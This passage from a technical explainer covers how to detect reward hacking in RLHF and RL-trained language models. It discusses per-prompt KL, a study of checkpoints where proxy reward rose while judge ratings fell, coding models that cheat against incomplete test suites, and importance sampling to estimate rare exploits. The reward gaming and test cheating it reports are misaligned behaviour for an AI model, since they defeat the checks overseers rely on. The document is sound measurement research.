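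An average KL can also hide a few prompts on which the policy has changed completely. If 95% of prompts are at 5 nats and 5% are at 105, the average is 10. The team should report the median per-prompt KL and the highest few percent as well. Four responses per prompt are barely enough for this, because one response's log-ratio has a standard deviation of more than 3 nats even when the KL is about 7. Prompts that look extreme need more samples.

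### Exploitation that average scores hide

Average rewards can hide local changes in the same way. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) looked for such cases in stored results from GPT-2-sized policies. Some were trained with PPO against a learned reward model, and others with DPO, which doesn't use one. The study covers 61 checkpoints and 64 prompts. Claude and GPT-4o mini rated the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 10, with Claude as the main judge.

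For each prompt, Abahana compared the responses at consecutive checkpoints and counted a case of reward hacking whenever the proxy reward rose and Claude's rating fell. In one such case, a reply about tax software named H&R Block and TurboTax. Two hundred steps later, the reply to the same prompt recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", and Claude's rating fell from 6 to 2.

This pattern appeared in 127 of 1,920 comparisons. In 3 of 12 settings, it appeared for individual prompts but never in the averages. PPO with no KL penalty had the highest rate, 14.5%.

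These counts probably include a lot of noise. The opposite pattern, with proxy reward falling and Claude's rating rising, is not exploitation, yet it appeared 122 times. In the three settings where the averages showed nothing, the two counts were 19 against 19, 12 against 9, and 1 against 4. Some of the individual cases look real, but the totals don't show that exploitation was more common than expected by chance. A better test would sample two sets of responses from the same checkpoint, count the same pattern between them, and subtract that rate from the observed one.

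The team in the example can reduce the noise by averaging its four responses per prompt. It can also look for prompts where gold reward falls across several checkpoints in a row, which is less likely to happen by chance.

### When the gold measure is wrong too

A gold model can reveal only the errors that it doesn't share with the proxy. Take the earlier example with plain, careful and padded answers, and suppose the gold model gives padded answers 1 instead of their true value of −1:

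| β | True quality | Quality according to the flawed gold model |
|---|---|---|
| no optimization | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.93 |

True quality peaks at β = 0.63, but the flawed gold model's scores show no peak. The gold model and the reward model are likely to share errors if they were trained on the same comparisons, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, or started from the same pretrained model. A judge from a different developer is a better choice, though it may also score long, confident answers higher.

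Using two judges helps find doubtful points on the chart. In Abahana's data, the two judges' average ratings moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 pairs of checkpoints, but only one disagreement remained when Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.1. Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence, since both could be making the same mistake.

Human ratings are the most direct check, but they are too expensive for every checkpoint. The team could ask people to compare responses from the apparent peak with responses from well past it. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. If the gold model scores the earlier responses higher 65% of the time and people prefer them 50% of the time, people don't notice the decline shown on the chart. People can also describe what is wrong with an answer, which lets the team add new exploits to its list.

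Human raters have blind spots too, and the reward model was trained on human choices. If the original labelers rewarded invented sources because they didn't check them, a second group of equally hurried labelers will do the same. For such exploits, a few dozen carefully fact-checked answers are more useful than hundreds of quick preference judgments.

The exploit counts need checking too. In Beigi and colleagues' coding study, human reviewers agreed with 92% of the 600 labels they checked from language-model judges. That level of agreement is good enough for a threshold of 25% but not for 2%. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of clean responses, even the reference policy will appear to pass a 2% threshold. To measure the false-positive rate, one can run the classifier on the reference policy's responses and read everything it flags.

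### Signs that come before onset

Beigi and colleagues tested whether a coding model's understanding of its reward could predict cheating. The reward came from an incomplete test suite, not a learned reward model. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same cheating programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. Their warning score, PRIME, is the share of programs for which the model answered all three questions well.

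The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, roughly 40 steps before cheating became frequent. Among checkpoints where the model cheated less than 5% of the time, those with a high score had a cheating rate of 37% 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score.

The comparison leaves out a simple alternative, the training step. Both the score and the cheating rate rose during training, so a high score may partly reflect how late the checkpoint came. The team also chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the results, although they say nearby values give the same order.

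A high score doesn't mean that cheating is about to start. When Beigi and colleagues switched a cheating model to the complete test suite, its cheating rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its score stayed at about 0.73. After they switched back, frequent cheating returned in 22 steps, though it had taken 164 to appear the first time. The score seems to measure whether the model knows how to cheat, while the reward determines whether it does. An equivalent score for RLHF would come from asking the policy which of two answers the reward model prefers and which is better.

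Abahana tried to predict which individual responses would get worse from measurements such as earlier scores, KL and length. When a case that later counted as hacking was compared with one that didn't, the model gave the hacking case the higher risk 82% of the time. But only about one in six of its warnings was correct, and the training and test data shared prompts and runs. The pattern it found was largely that high ratings fall and low proxy rewards rise, which is what random variation would produce.

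### Estimating exploits too rare to observe

Even if none of 30,000 responses contains an exploit, the true rate could still be one in 10,000. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling, which samples from a model that exploits more often and corrects for the difference:

estimated rate = average of [1 if the response exploits, otherwise 0] · p(opening)/q(opening)

Here p is the probability that the model under study begins its reasoning with that opening, and q is the probability that the helper model does. If the helper writes an opening 1,000 times as often as the model under study, each exploit that follows that opening counts as one thousandth of an exploit.

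The model under study was GPT-OSS 20B, which learned to exploit coding problems through supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The helper was a copy of the same model, fine-tuned on exploits without reasoning. It still produced reasoning when prompted, and that reasoning often led to exploits and was fairly natural for the original model.

| Training step | Estimated rate | Observed rate |
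|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of between 60 and about 100,000, and some later ones were impossible. EleutherAI found the cause in the model's reasoning, which did not mention exploiting anything in 62.5% of successful exploits at step 15, compared with 17% at step 44. The early exploits looked accidental, while the helper's openings mainly covered deliberate ones.

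The trend in the estimates was more useful. Calculated from the first 14 steps, it perfectly separated the six cases in which exploits later exceeded 10% of responses from the ten in which they didn't. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method was mostly distinguishing between two very different kinds of training. EleutherAI says predicting exploits within one reinforcement learning run would be much harder.

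Both methods also start from known exploits. Beigi and colleagues needed a set of cheating programs to ask about, and EleutherAI needed examples to train the helper. Someone must also define what counts as exploiting before SimHack, the simulator described earlier, can forecast an onset. For an exploit that nobody has thought of, the best available method is to sort each checkpoint's responses by the gap between proxy and gold reward and read the top fifty. This will miss an exploit that the gold measure also rewards, so the same reader should also read fifty responses chosen at random.
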